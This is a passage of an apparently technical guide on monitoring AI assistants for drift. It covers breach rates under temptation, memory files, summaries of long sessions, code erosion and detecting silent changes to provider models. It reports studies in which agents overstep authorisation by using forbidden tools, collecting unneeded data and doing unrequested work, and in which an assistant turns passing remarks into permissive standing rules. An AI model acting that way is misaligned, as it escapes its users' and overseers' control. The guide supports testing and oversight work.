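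The study tested 13 models on 648 purpose-built tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that wasn't permitted. Depending on the model, 3% to 61% of runs included a breach. The rate was highest among the models that completed the most tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92% of tasks and committed a breach in 57% of runs. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without a breach for 86% of the tasks analysed. Because every task included a temptation, the results show how often models commit a breach when tempted, but not how often such temptations arise in ordinary work.

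Llama 4 Maverick, the model with the 3% breach rate, completed only 27% of the tasks. When Cao and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write a plan before acting, its breach rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of its breach-free runs that succeeded also fell, from 94% to 23%. A per-round plot of breaches should therefore have a plot of completed tasks beside it. Otherwise, an assistant that gradually stops completing tasks will appear to become safer.

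The breaches recurred when Cao and colleagues ran the same task again. Across four repetitions, each model's overall breach rate varied by less than 2 percentage points. For the three models that overstepped in more than half their runs, a task that produced any breach produced one in roughly 85% of its repetitions. Most of the variation was between tasks, so a team with a limited budget would learn more by adding tasks than by repeating old ones. However, each repetition starts the assistant afresh, so these figures don't show whether an assistant that oversteps at round 5 will do so more often at round 50.

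Some evidence suggests that assistants overstep in different ways at different points in a single run. They tended to collect unnecessary data in the first half. In the second half, they more often did unrequested work or carried on after the task was finished, and use of forbidden tools came latest. A test that stopped after the first few actions would catch the unnecessary data collection but miss most of the rest. The order may partly reflect how the tasks were designed, because each opportunity to overstep appears in the result of an earlier, permitted step.

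### What remains in memory

Some assistants carry part of their context into new sessions. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps files about its user, its tools and its own standing instructions, and updates them as it works. They simulated ordinary 24-turn conversations and examined how the files changed. The risk is that the assistant turns a passing remark into a permanent rule. Suppose the user says of one temporary folder, "You needn't ask about these." If the assistant saves "User prefers not to confirm deletions", it may break R01 in every later session, even though the model and system prompt haven't changed.

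Xu and colleagues gave each set of changes a Harm Score, which rises when the new text weakens the need for permission, widens the use of tools or encourages the assistant to act without checks. Changes to the main memory, instruction and tool files count three times as much as changes to short-term notes. The average score after routine conversations ranged from 3.9 to 6.7 across four models used to run OpenClaw.

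For comparison, they added one message with a malicious instruction to the same conversations. The scores stayed within about one point of the routine ones, and some were lower. The routine messages may therefore be responsible for most of the harm. The score may also be poor at distinguishing a dangerous instruction from a careless note. In either case, it measures what the assistant wrote in its files, not whether it did something like delete data without authorisation.

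Session copying can close that gap. After each day of use, the tester would save the assistant's stored files, start a new session with them and run the R01 probes. Runs with the original files would serve as the control. If breaches are more common with the newer files, the tester can restore one file at a time to find the sentence responsible.

Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a separate model reads each change to the stored files and reverses those it judges dangerous. This brought the Harm Score close to zero but caused many false alarms, so users would also lose some harmless preferences.

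An assistant can change its tools as well as its memory while it works. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, point out that a coding agent may write a testing script in one round and use it in later ones, which lets it make edits it could not have checked before. They argue that audits triggered only by a new model would miss this kind of change to the agent. They propose an experiment to test the idea but have not run it.

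### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a session approaches the maximum context length, many coding tools replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. The assistant then continues from the summary, which might have removed the odd tone that built up earlier or made it persist.

Ding and colleagues measured persona drift before and after 169 compactions. The average change was −0.03 points, within the margin of 0.08 they had set in advance as too small to matter. Compaction therefore neither corrected the drift nor made it noticeably worse.

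That result doesn't extend to safety rules, because a model can recover its coding manner from any summary of coding work but can't recover a specific rule that the summary omits. Tools usually send the full system prompt with every request, so a rule there should survive. But if the user typed "never touch the invoices folder" at round 3, the rule exists only in the conversation, and the summary has to include it.

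Losses of this kind would accumulate, because each new summary is based on the last one. Suppose each compaction has an independent 5% chance of dropping the rule about invoices. After six compactions, the number in Ding and colleagues' main session, the chance that the rule has gone is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

To test for this, a team can copy the session just before and just after each compaction, run the same probes on both copies and read the summary. If the summary omits the rule, the summariser needs fixing, but if the assistant ignores a rule that the summary includes, the fault lies elsewhere.

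### Code the assistant keeps extending

When an assistant keeps extending its own code, each commit is a round, and a poor decision in the second commit can cause problems in the ninth. The two main experiments on this effect measure whether the code works and how well it is organised, but they don't measure safety.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, gave 13 coding agents 26 projects of between 5 and 15 rounds. Each round brought a new requirement, and some of them corrected or contradicted earlier ones. After every round, a program tested all the requirements still in force. Shen and colleagues scored the agents in two ways:

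| | Isolated score | Persistent score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A correct reference solution to all earlier rounds | The agent's own code |
| Attempts | One | Four, with credit if any passes |
| After a failure | Later rounds are still tested | All later rounds score zero |
| Pass rate | 52–57% in rounds 3 to 8 | 46.7% in round 1, 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5, 7.7% in round 10 |

The gap between the scores partly reflects different scoring rules, though Shen and colleagues attribute much of it to damage from the agent's own earlier code. Allowing four attempts raises the persistent score, which is why it is higher than the isolated score in round 1. Scoring zero after a failure lowers the persistent score, and this effect grows with every round.

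A calculation shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose an agent's earlier code never causes it trouble, and every attempt has an independent 55% chance of passing each round. One attempt would pass all of the first five rounds about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), and at least one of four attempts would do so about 19% of the time. Over ten rounds, the four-attempt figure would drop to about 1%. The measured scores were higher, at 21.3% and 7.7%. Real attempts at the same project aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't model the experiment, but it shows that scores can fall steeply even if the agent's work doesn't get worse.

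The ratios between the persistent scores imply that an agent still passing had an average chance of passing one more round of roughly 76% between rounds 1 and 3, 89% between rounds 3 and 5, and 82% between rounds 5 and 10. Failures accumulate, but these ratios don't clearly show that each round is harder to pass than the one before. They are rough because only the longer projects have a tenth round. A cleaner comparison would match the attempts that reached a given round with an equal number of attempts by the same agent at the same round, starting from the reference code.

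The two scores are still useful together because they rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest isolated score, at 78.9%, but came third on the persistent one with 44.0%, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Consistency also fell over the rounds. When at least one of the four attempts passed a round, all four passed it 67% of the time in round 1 but only 20% in round 5. A user with one attempt at a long project will do considerably worse than the best-of-four score suggests.

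*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets agents continue after a failure, which avoids automatic zeros. The benchmark has 36 projects with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. Any decline must therefore come from the agent's earlier code or from harder tasks, not from a long context.

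No agent completed a whole project. The best of the 15, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues excluded the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, the figure rose to 28.1%. So at nearly half the checkpoints where its new features worked, GPT-5.5 failed at least one earlier test. Across the agents, the pass rate on the basic tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as projects went on. The later specifications may have been harder, and Orlanski and colleagues had no equivalent of the reference code to rule this out.

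Their main interest was in the code's structure. They measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. A function's weight is its number of independent paths (its cyclomatic complexity, *CC*) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)} \qquad\quad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } CC > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

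A program might have ten small functions, each with complexity 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with complexity 20 and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 20 each and the large one weighs 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds its next feature by expanding the large function to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%, although every test may still pass.

Erosion rose in 77% of the projects, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written repositories, which also got worse less often. Asking for clean code reduced the initial verbosity by up to about a third but did not slow its growth. A team that tested this instruction only at the first checkpoint would greatly overestimate how well it worked.

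Tangled code could become a safety problem, for example if a permission check disappears among the branches of a 400-line function, but erosion scores can't show whether this has happened. To measure security over repeated edits, a team would write security requirements, such as "No request may delete another user's records", and test all of them after every commit. The tests should also cover features that the latest commit wasn't supposed to touch, because Orlanski and colleagues found many failures there.

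### When only some tasks reach the later rounds

A plot of results by round is misleading if each point covers different tasks or sessions. This selection error often arises when an agent gets another round only on the tasks it has not yet solved. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. They point out that the unsolved tasks were also becoming fewer and harder.

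Suppose there are 100 tasks. In any round, the agent has an 80% chance of solving each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of the 50 hard ones. These chances never change, yet the average results look like a rapid decline:

| Round | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Solved this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 12.5 | 23% |
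| 3 | 2 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 13% |

When only successful work continues, the error is in the opposite direction and can hide a decline. In EvoCode-Bench, the agents still working at round 10 are mostly the stronger ones on the easier projects, so their chance of passing another round could stay the same even if long projects made every agent worse.

Logs from real users have the same bias. Suppose half of all sessions have a 1% chance of a breach per round, half have a 10% chance, and users stop as soon as a breach occurs. The breach rate would be 5.5% in round 1 and about 2.3% among the sessions still running at round 20. The assistant would seem to become safer with use because most of the higher-risk sessions had already ended.

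The remedy is to choose the sessions and rounds in advance and test every session at every chosen round. Copying recorded sessions makes this practical, because the tester can probe round 20 whether or not an earlier probe failed. If some sessions are shorter, the team should compare early and late rounds within the sessions that have both, and state how many sessions each data point includes.

A decline over rounds may also have nothing to do with AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the amount of code changed per commit fell steadily over 401 recent development sessions, and in much the same way over 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed.

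### Early shifts and slow accumulation

Whether drift accumulates depends on the behaviour, and the evidence is weakest for the behaviours that matter most.

| Behaviour | Pattern over rounds | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manner and stated preferences | Appears early in most models, then stays level or declines slightly | Style |
| Keeping to an output format | Same average at two late points, with individual formats moving both ways | Instruction-following |
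| Exceeding authorisation | Varies by type within one run, and unknown over a long session | Safety |
| Stored memory | Riskier text after 24 ordinary turns, with the path between unknown | Safety of stored text, not of actions |
| Working code | Failures accumulate, but the risk per round may be steady | Correctness |
| Structure of code | Gets worse in about three-quarters of projects | Quality |

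One explanation fits most of these results. A model rereads its context at each step, and once that context is clearly a coding session, more coding changes the model's behaviour little. Problems in files accumulate, however, because a bad function or a careless note in memory stays until someone removes it. If this explanation is right, any weakening of a rule the assistant can still see should appear early, while a rule that has to survive in saved notes or summaries should be lost gradually. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

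They also did not measure whether an assistant that asks before deleting a file at round 1 still asks at round 80. A team that relies on R01 has to test this itself, using copies from both the first few dozen steps and late in the session, and a separate set of runs that start from the assistant's saved memory.

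## Scheduled checks: finding changes nobody announced

A team learns little from testing saved memory and long sessions if the provider changes the model the following week. An unannounced change comes with no commit, so the team needs scheduled checks to find it promptly.

### Aliases, pinned names and gateways

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. An alias, such as one ending in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. A pinned name, which often includes a date, is supposed to always point to the same version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the public documentation and contracts of five model developers and one hosting company. Four of the six redirect aliases to newer models, and Mistral states that this can happen without notice. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

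Pinned names are safer, but they don't hold constant everything that affects a response. Anthropic's promise is the firmest, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in a changelog, and a team would have had to read it to know about the switch.

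Some teams reach models through a gateway, a reseller that offers many companies' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise models from their answers to 55 questions, then used it on ten gateways. When they called GPT-5 directly, the classifier recognised 97% of responses as GPT-5's. Through the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below 50% on three. These results can't prove that a gateway substituted another model, and they cover the gateways only at one point in time. But a team that buys through a gateway should also test through it, since a direct test of the provider could miss a substitution.

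### One name, opposite results two months apart

Facchini recounts that in 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found large differences between March and June in how GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. However, they were comparing two explicitly different versions.

A more recent audit covers behaviour closer to a safety contract. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who is drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in conversations of 20 turns. Fourteen opening messages, two ChatGPT models and two interfaces (the website and the API) made 56 conversations. Two research assistants read every reply and marked four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They gave each instance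 a strength from 1 to 3. The average totals per reply were:

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.3 | 3.2 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse through the API than on the website, but ChatGPT-5 looked somewhat better. A team therefore can't estimate what website users experience by applying a standard correction to API results. It has to run its scheduled checks through the same interface as its users.

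Kirgis and colleagues ran these tests in early October 2025. They compared the API results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In October, under the same model name, the helpful ones clearly outweighed the harmful ones. A team that had tested only in August would have had badly outdated results by October, although in this case the model had improved.

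ChatGPT-4o's API results stayed roughly level over the same period, so a general fault in the test or the grader probably doesn't explain the shift. But each comparison rests on only 14 conversations, and nobody repeated them on an unchanged model to measure the noise, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, was also an alias that OpenAI documents as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind it was meant to change when ChatGPT's did.

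### Watching the probabilities of one token

Repeating a full benchmark often enough to tell when such a change happened is expensive. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper signal in the log probabilities, or logprobs, that some services return with each token for the most likely candidates. A probability of 50% has a logprob of about −0.69.

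The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. This can work because most updates to a model, such as further training or lower-precision storage, alter nearly all its weights and so slightly shift its response to almost any input. The logprobs also vary a little from request to request on an unchanged model, for the reasons of rounding and server load described earlier. The tester therefore sends the same request *N* times before and *N* times after a possible change, and averages each token's logprob in both sets. If *m* different tokens appear in the results, the size of the change is

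$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}\right|$$

where *ā*ᵢ is the average logprob of token *i*. When a token is missing from one response because the service returns only the top few, the tester gives it the lowest logprob in that response.

Suppose only two tokens appear. One goes from an average of −0.69 to −0.62, and the other from −1.20 to −1.35. *S* is then (0.07 + 0.15)/2 = 0.11. To find out whether noise could produce a value that large, the tester uses a permutation test. With ten responses in each set, a program repeatedly divides all 20 at random into two groups of ten and recalculates *S* each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

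Chauvin and colleagues tried this on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it further, deleting some weights or adding random noise to them, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They then compared their method with one that checks whether the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed, and another that compares the wording of replies to 25 prompts. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a pair of different versions than to a pair of identical ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

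| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of replies | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking is slightly more accurate than the algebra questions, though that difference is uncertain, and it costs less than a thousandth as much. These prices cover one pass through each method's prompts every hour. Since a test uses ten passes from each side, a fresh set of ten takes ten hours to collect. Logprob tracking could also detect much smaller changes. It reliably detected when Chauvin and colleagues had deleted about one weight in a thousand, while the comparison of wording detected deletions only when half the weights were gone. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA adapters, which alter a model far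 less than ordinary training does. In one small model, a single step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent their one-letter request every hour, for more than four months, to 189 endpoints from ten providers, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The monitoring time for all endpoints adds up to 42.8 years, so the rate was about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

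Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights don't change, but the company serving them chooses the precision, software and hardware, and can serve something else under the same name. The sample also contained more of these models. By the providers' own totals, companies that mainly host open-weight models accounted for about three-quarters of the observation time. Their endpoints averaged roughly 1.1 changes a year each, compared with 0.3 for those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The lower rate is based on only three changes, none of them on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

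Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly. Without a list of real changes, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the method missed.

The field study probably missed some changes because of its alarm rule. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues required *S* to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above had an *S* of 0.11, so it would have gone unreported. The laboratory results show what the method can detect in a direct comparison, but the field study counted only large, abrupt changes.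 It also compared each day with the day before, so it could have missed a gradual change.

The main practical limit is access to logprobs. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned them. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

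### When the service returns only text

For the remaining services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Consider a prompt with two leading tokens, A and B. If *g* is the gap between the scores the model gives them and *τ* is the temperature, the probability of A is

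$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}$$

When the two tokens tie exactly, *g* is 0 and the model picks each half the time. If an update then raises A's score by 0.01, the probability of A at a temperature of 0.001 rises from 50% to 99.995%. On an ordinary prompt, where A already leads by a full point, the same update has no visible effect because the model picks A nearly every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on ordinary prompts and almost arbitrarily easy to detect on border inputs.

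Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding makes them fairly common. To find them, a program sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose answers differ. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears. A later check sends five of the prompts three times each, for 15 requests in total, and compares the answers with the record. The check uses several prompts because three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

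This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so they did not test the method on the most expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it could not see the first token.

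They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the hosting company Together AI had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January. Two others may have been similar substitutions, and the remaining five had no such explanation. The logprob study had no confirmed cases. A change had to persist for at least four days to count as lasting, so a team using this rule would take at least four days to detect one.

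### A changed model and a broken contract

Neither method measures safety. When the answer to "x" changes, the team knows that something about the model or its servers is different, but the assistant may still ask before deleting files as often as before. In one of the 37 changes in the logprob study, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens. Withdrawing an assistant over such an alarm would probably have been unnecessary.

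The reverse error, taking a steady answer to "x" as proof that the assistant still meets its contract, is more dangerous. Some changes affect only certain requests. A new safety filter may act only on messages that look risky, so the response to a single letter would stay the same. Anthropic made a change of this kind in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI has announced that it may route sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and a one-letter message is unlikely to be rerouted.

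Faults that affect only some servers are also hard to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, an average of two or three of the 15 requests in a text-only check would have reached a faulty server, and so few unusual answers might not have triggered an alarm.

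The team therefore needs both the smaller test, to check whether the model has changed, and the full probe set, to check whether the assistant now breaks its contract more often.

### A cheap test that triggers the full one

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking to decide when to investigate more thoroughly, though they didn't test this. It could work as follows for the deletion rule R01.

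Every hour, a program sends "x" directly to the model, without the assistant's system prompt or tools. The team's commits can't affect this request, so an alarm points to the provider, the gateway or their servers. When an alarm sounds, the program repeats the test to rule out a brief disturbance. If the change persists, the team runs the R01 probes on the last version of the assistant that passed, with no new edits, and compares the breach rate with the fixed 2% baseline.

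If the rate is still close to 2%, the team records the date of the change and carries on. If it has clearly risen, the team can rewrite the prompt or move to another model. Either fix is a commit and must pass the usual gate. In both cases, the logprob test needs a new reference, because the old logprobs came from a model the provider no longer serves. The baseline for R01 should stay at 2%, as it does from commit to commit.

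The hourly test needs a very strict alarm threshold. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, independent hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so the team would run the full probe set more than once a day on average. The team can measure how much *S* normally varies over several weeks without known changes, then set the threshold well above that range.

This could save a lot of money when the assistant is expensive to run. Suppose a full test of R01 takes 140 runs at $5 each, or $700. Running it daily would cost about $256,000 a year. Running it once a month and after each detected change, at the field study's rate of 0.86 changes a year, would cost about $9,000, and the cheap test would add almost nothing to that.

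The cheaper procedure is less sensitive, because it catches a harmful change only if both tests detect it. If the cheap test detects 90% of harmful changes and the full probe set detects 80% of those it examines, the procedure finds only 72%. The 90% figure is invented, and no published study supplies a real one. The laboratory results concern changes to weights in general, and harmful changes may be easier or harder to detect than average. The monthly test in the calculation therefore runs even when no alarm has sounded. Only this test can find a new filter, routing rule or small adapter that leaves the answer to "x" unchanged. How often to run it depends on its cost and on how long a delay in detection is acceptable.

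A team should also save the identifying information that already comes with each response. Many services return the name of the model that answered, and some return a system fingerprint, a code that usually changes when the provider replaces the model. If the code changes, the team has a good reason to run the probes. An unchanged name is weak evidence that the model is unchanged, since Facchini measured a change in one Claude model over five weeks while the name in its responses stayed the same.

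### Fairness audits with no expiry date

Facchini measured that change in a study of how long a fairness audit stays accurate. Such an audit is usually a one-shot benchmark, but employers in New York City can rely on one for up to a year when they use a hiring tool. In a simulated investment fund, a model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 requests in total.

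Only one of the four models in the first audit, a pinned version of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. The prompts were identical in both years. In 2025, the model offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. In 2026, the gap was about €13,000, and an earlier preference for founders with French names had disappeared.

The evidence for a change is weaker than these figures suggest. Facchini treated each of the 36 founder names as one unit, much as Kaplan did with the paraphrases of a question. A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but no single effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall pattern had probably changed, but which preferences changed is uncertain. The repeat after five weeks served as a rough null test and found no detectable difference in any of the nine effects. The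 2025 responses didn't include the name of the model that answered, so the comparison relies on the code that sent the requests to identify the model.

The general direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, which covered models from five developers. On six different pitches in October 2026, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. An auditor could have predicted that a new model would favour these founders, but not by how much or in what way.

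Bias can grow in one form while shrinking in another, as it did between two DeepSeek models. With the older model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to receive funding than founders from ordinary universities. With its successor, they were 33 points more likely. Yet among the founders who did receive funding, the gap in the average amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Under a contract that limited only the gap in amounts, the newer model would have looked like an improvement, even though far more founders from ordinary universities were getting nothing.

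Facchini's study is a single-author preprint. Facchini developed the theory behind it after collecting the first two rounds of data and used AI to draft much of the text. The test was repeated only once for each model, five weeks later, so short-term changes are hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about a quarter in that time, but its responses also arrived at two quite different speeds during the second run, and one repeat isn't enough to tell whether the model had changed or simply varies that much.

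For most of the older models, Facchini could compare the successor only with results from a year earlier, so he could not separate the effect of the new model from other changes. Only OpenAI's old and new models were both available on the same day. A team that learns of a retirement should run both models on its full probe set while it still can, and it may have less time than it expects. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice for models like GPT-4.1, but in October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in three months.

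## How often to sample

The delay in detecting a change consists of the wait for the next check and the time needed to gather enough evidence to tell the change from noise. Testing more often shortens only the wait. If the total number of probes is fixed, more frequent tests have to be smaller, so each one provides less evidence.

A team monitoring the deletion rule R01 with 700 probes a week could run 100 a day or all 700 on Monday. Factories faced the same choice in inspection. *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean* (Weiler, 1952) compared small, frequent samples with large, infrequent ones and derived a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection.

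### The cumulative-sum chart

A team that runs 100 probes a day and judges each day separately throws away Tuesday's evidence on Wednesday. The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward. It scores each run in the same way as the sequential probability ratio test used for commits. For a 2% breach rate against 6%, a breach adds 1.10 and a clean run subtracts 0.042. But the chart has no line at which the assistant passes. Whenever the score would fall below zero, it goes back to zero:

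$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > b$$

Here *z*ₜ is the amount added or subtracted for run *t*, and *b* is the alarm line.

The reset is necessary because monitoring has no natural end. Without it, an assistant that kept to its 2% baseline for a year would reach a score of about −690. If its breach rate then rose to 6%, the score would take more than eight months to return to zero. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain the reset another way. Nobody knows when a change might have started, so the chart in effect checks every possible starting point and keeps the one that best fits a change, while storing only one number.

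Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 6% on Monday night, and the team updates the score once a day:

| Day | Breaches in 100 probes | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | −1.89 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 6 | +2.67 | 2.67 |
| Wednesday | 5 | +1.53 | 4.21 |
| Thursday | 7 | +3.81 | 8.02 |
| Friday | 6 | +2.67 | 10.70 |

With an alarm line of 9.2, the chart raises an alarm on Friday. A team that judged each day separately might wait for eight breaches in one day, which an unchanged assistant would reach about once in three years. That team would have had no alarm all week.

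The height of the line determines how often false alarms occur. Page measured this with the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. If the team wants an average of at least *γ* probes between false alarms, it can set the line at *b* = ln *γ*, a standard result given in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025). For 10,000 probes, or about 14 weeks of testing, the line is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2.

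A higher line also delays real alarms, but the delay is small compared with the drop in false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the line, and at a 6% breach rate the score climbs that far in about 86 probes, which take less than a day. Other methods can't do much better when both breach rates are known. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that the chart's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. Wang and Xie credit George Moustakides with a later proof that it is exactly optimal.

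Even so, a team shouldn't raise the alarm line just until false alarms stop. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing the fairness of medical risk models, tried three alarm lines on 48 simulated streams of patient data. The strictest line produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but *KAISEN* warns against choosing it for that reason, because a faulty model keeps scoring patients during the longer delay before an alarm. Average delays can also make a strict line look better than it is, because they leave out changes the chart missed altogether.

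### Seven hundred probes a week

The number of probes needed to detect a change is roughly the height of the chart's line divided by the average gain in score per probe. At a 6% breach rate, the score gains about 0.0267 per probe, as in the test for commits. Reaching a line at 9.21 therefore takes about 344 probes, or 3.4 days at 100 probes a day.

If the team runs all 700 probes once a week, the next batch comes an average of 3.5 days after a change at a random moment. That batch usually contains enough evidence for an alarm. Spreading the probes over the week would detect the change almost no sooner in this case, because collecting enough evidence would take about as long as waiting for the batch.

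For a larger jump, to a rate of 20%, the average gain is about 0.186 and the chart needs only 49 probes.

| Breach rate after the change | Probes needed | 100 a day, spread evenly | 700 once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 344 | 3.4 days | 3.5 days |
| 20% | 49 | half a day | 3.5 days |
| 100% | 9 | about 2 hours | 3.5 days |

Spreading the probes helps most with large changes, which are also the ones a team most wants to catch quickly.

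These figures are approximate because they ignore the last breach, which usually carries the score past the line, and the resets to zero, which shorten the climb. Correcting for both reduces 344 to about 320. The calculation also assumes that the score is zero when the change happens. This start gives the worst-case delay (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022), so the real delay will often be a little shorter. At a 6% breach rate, however, a weekly batch would fall short of the line about 4% of the time. The team would then wait another week, which adds about 0.3 days to the average delay.

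Simple division overestimates the number of probes needed to detect small changes. At a breach rate of 4%, the score rises very slowly on average, and division gives about 2,300 probes. A closer approximation gives about 1,200, because chance often pushes the score past the threshold sooner. Either schedule would take around 12 days to run 1,200 probes.

The rule for false alarms is very cautious. It guarantees an average of at least 10,000 probes between false alarms, but a closer approximation for this chart is about 750,000, or one false alarm every 20 years. Lowering the line to 4.9 would reduce the average to about 10,000 and detect a 6% rate after about 160 probes. Daily testing would then take 1.6 days, while the weekly batch would still take 3.5, so spreading the probes over the week would help with moderate changes too.

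Lowering the line is risky if the baseline is uncertain. Suppose the assistant's true breach rate has always been 2.5%, but the team measured it as 2%. With the lower line, the average interval between false alarms would fall from about 10,000 probes to 3,100, or about a month. With the line at 9.2, the interval would still be about 59,000 probes, or more than a year and a half. A team with a roughly measured baseline should probably keep the higher line, or improve the baseline before lowering it.

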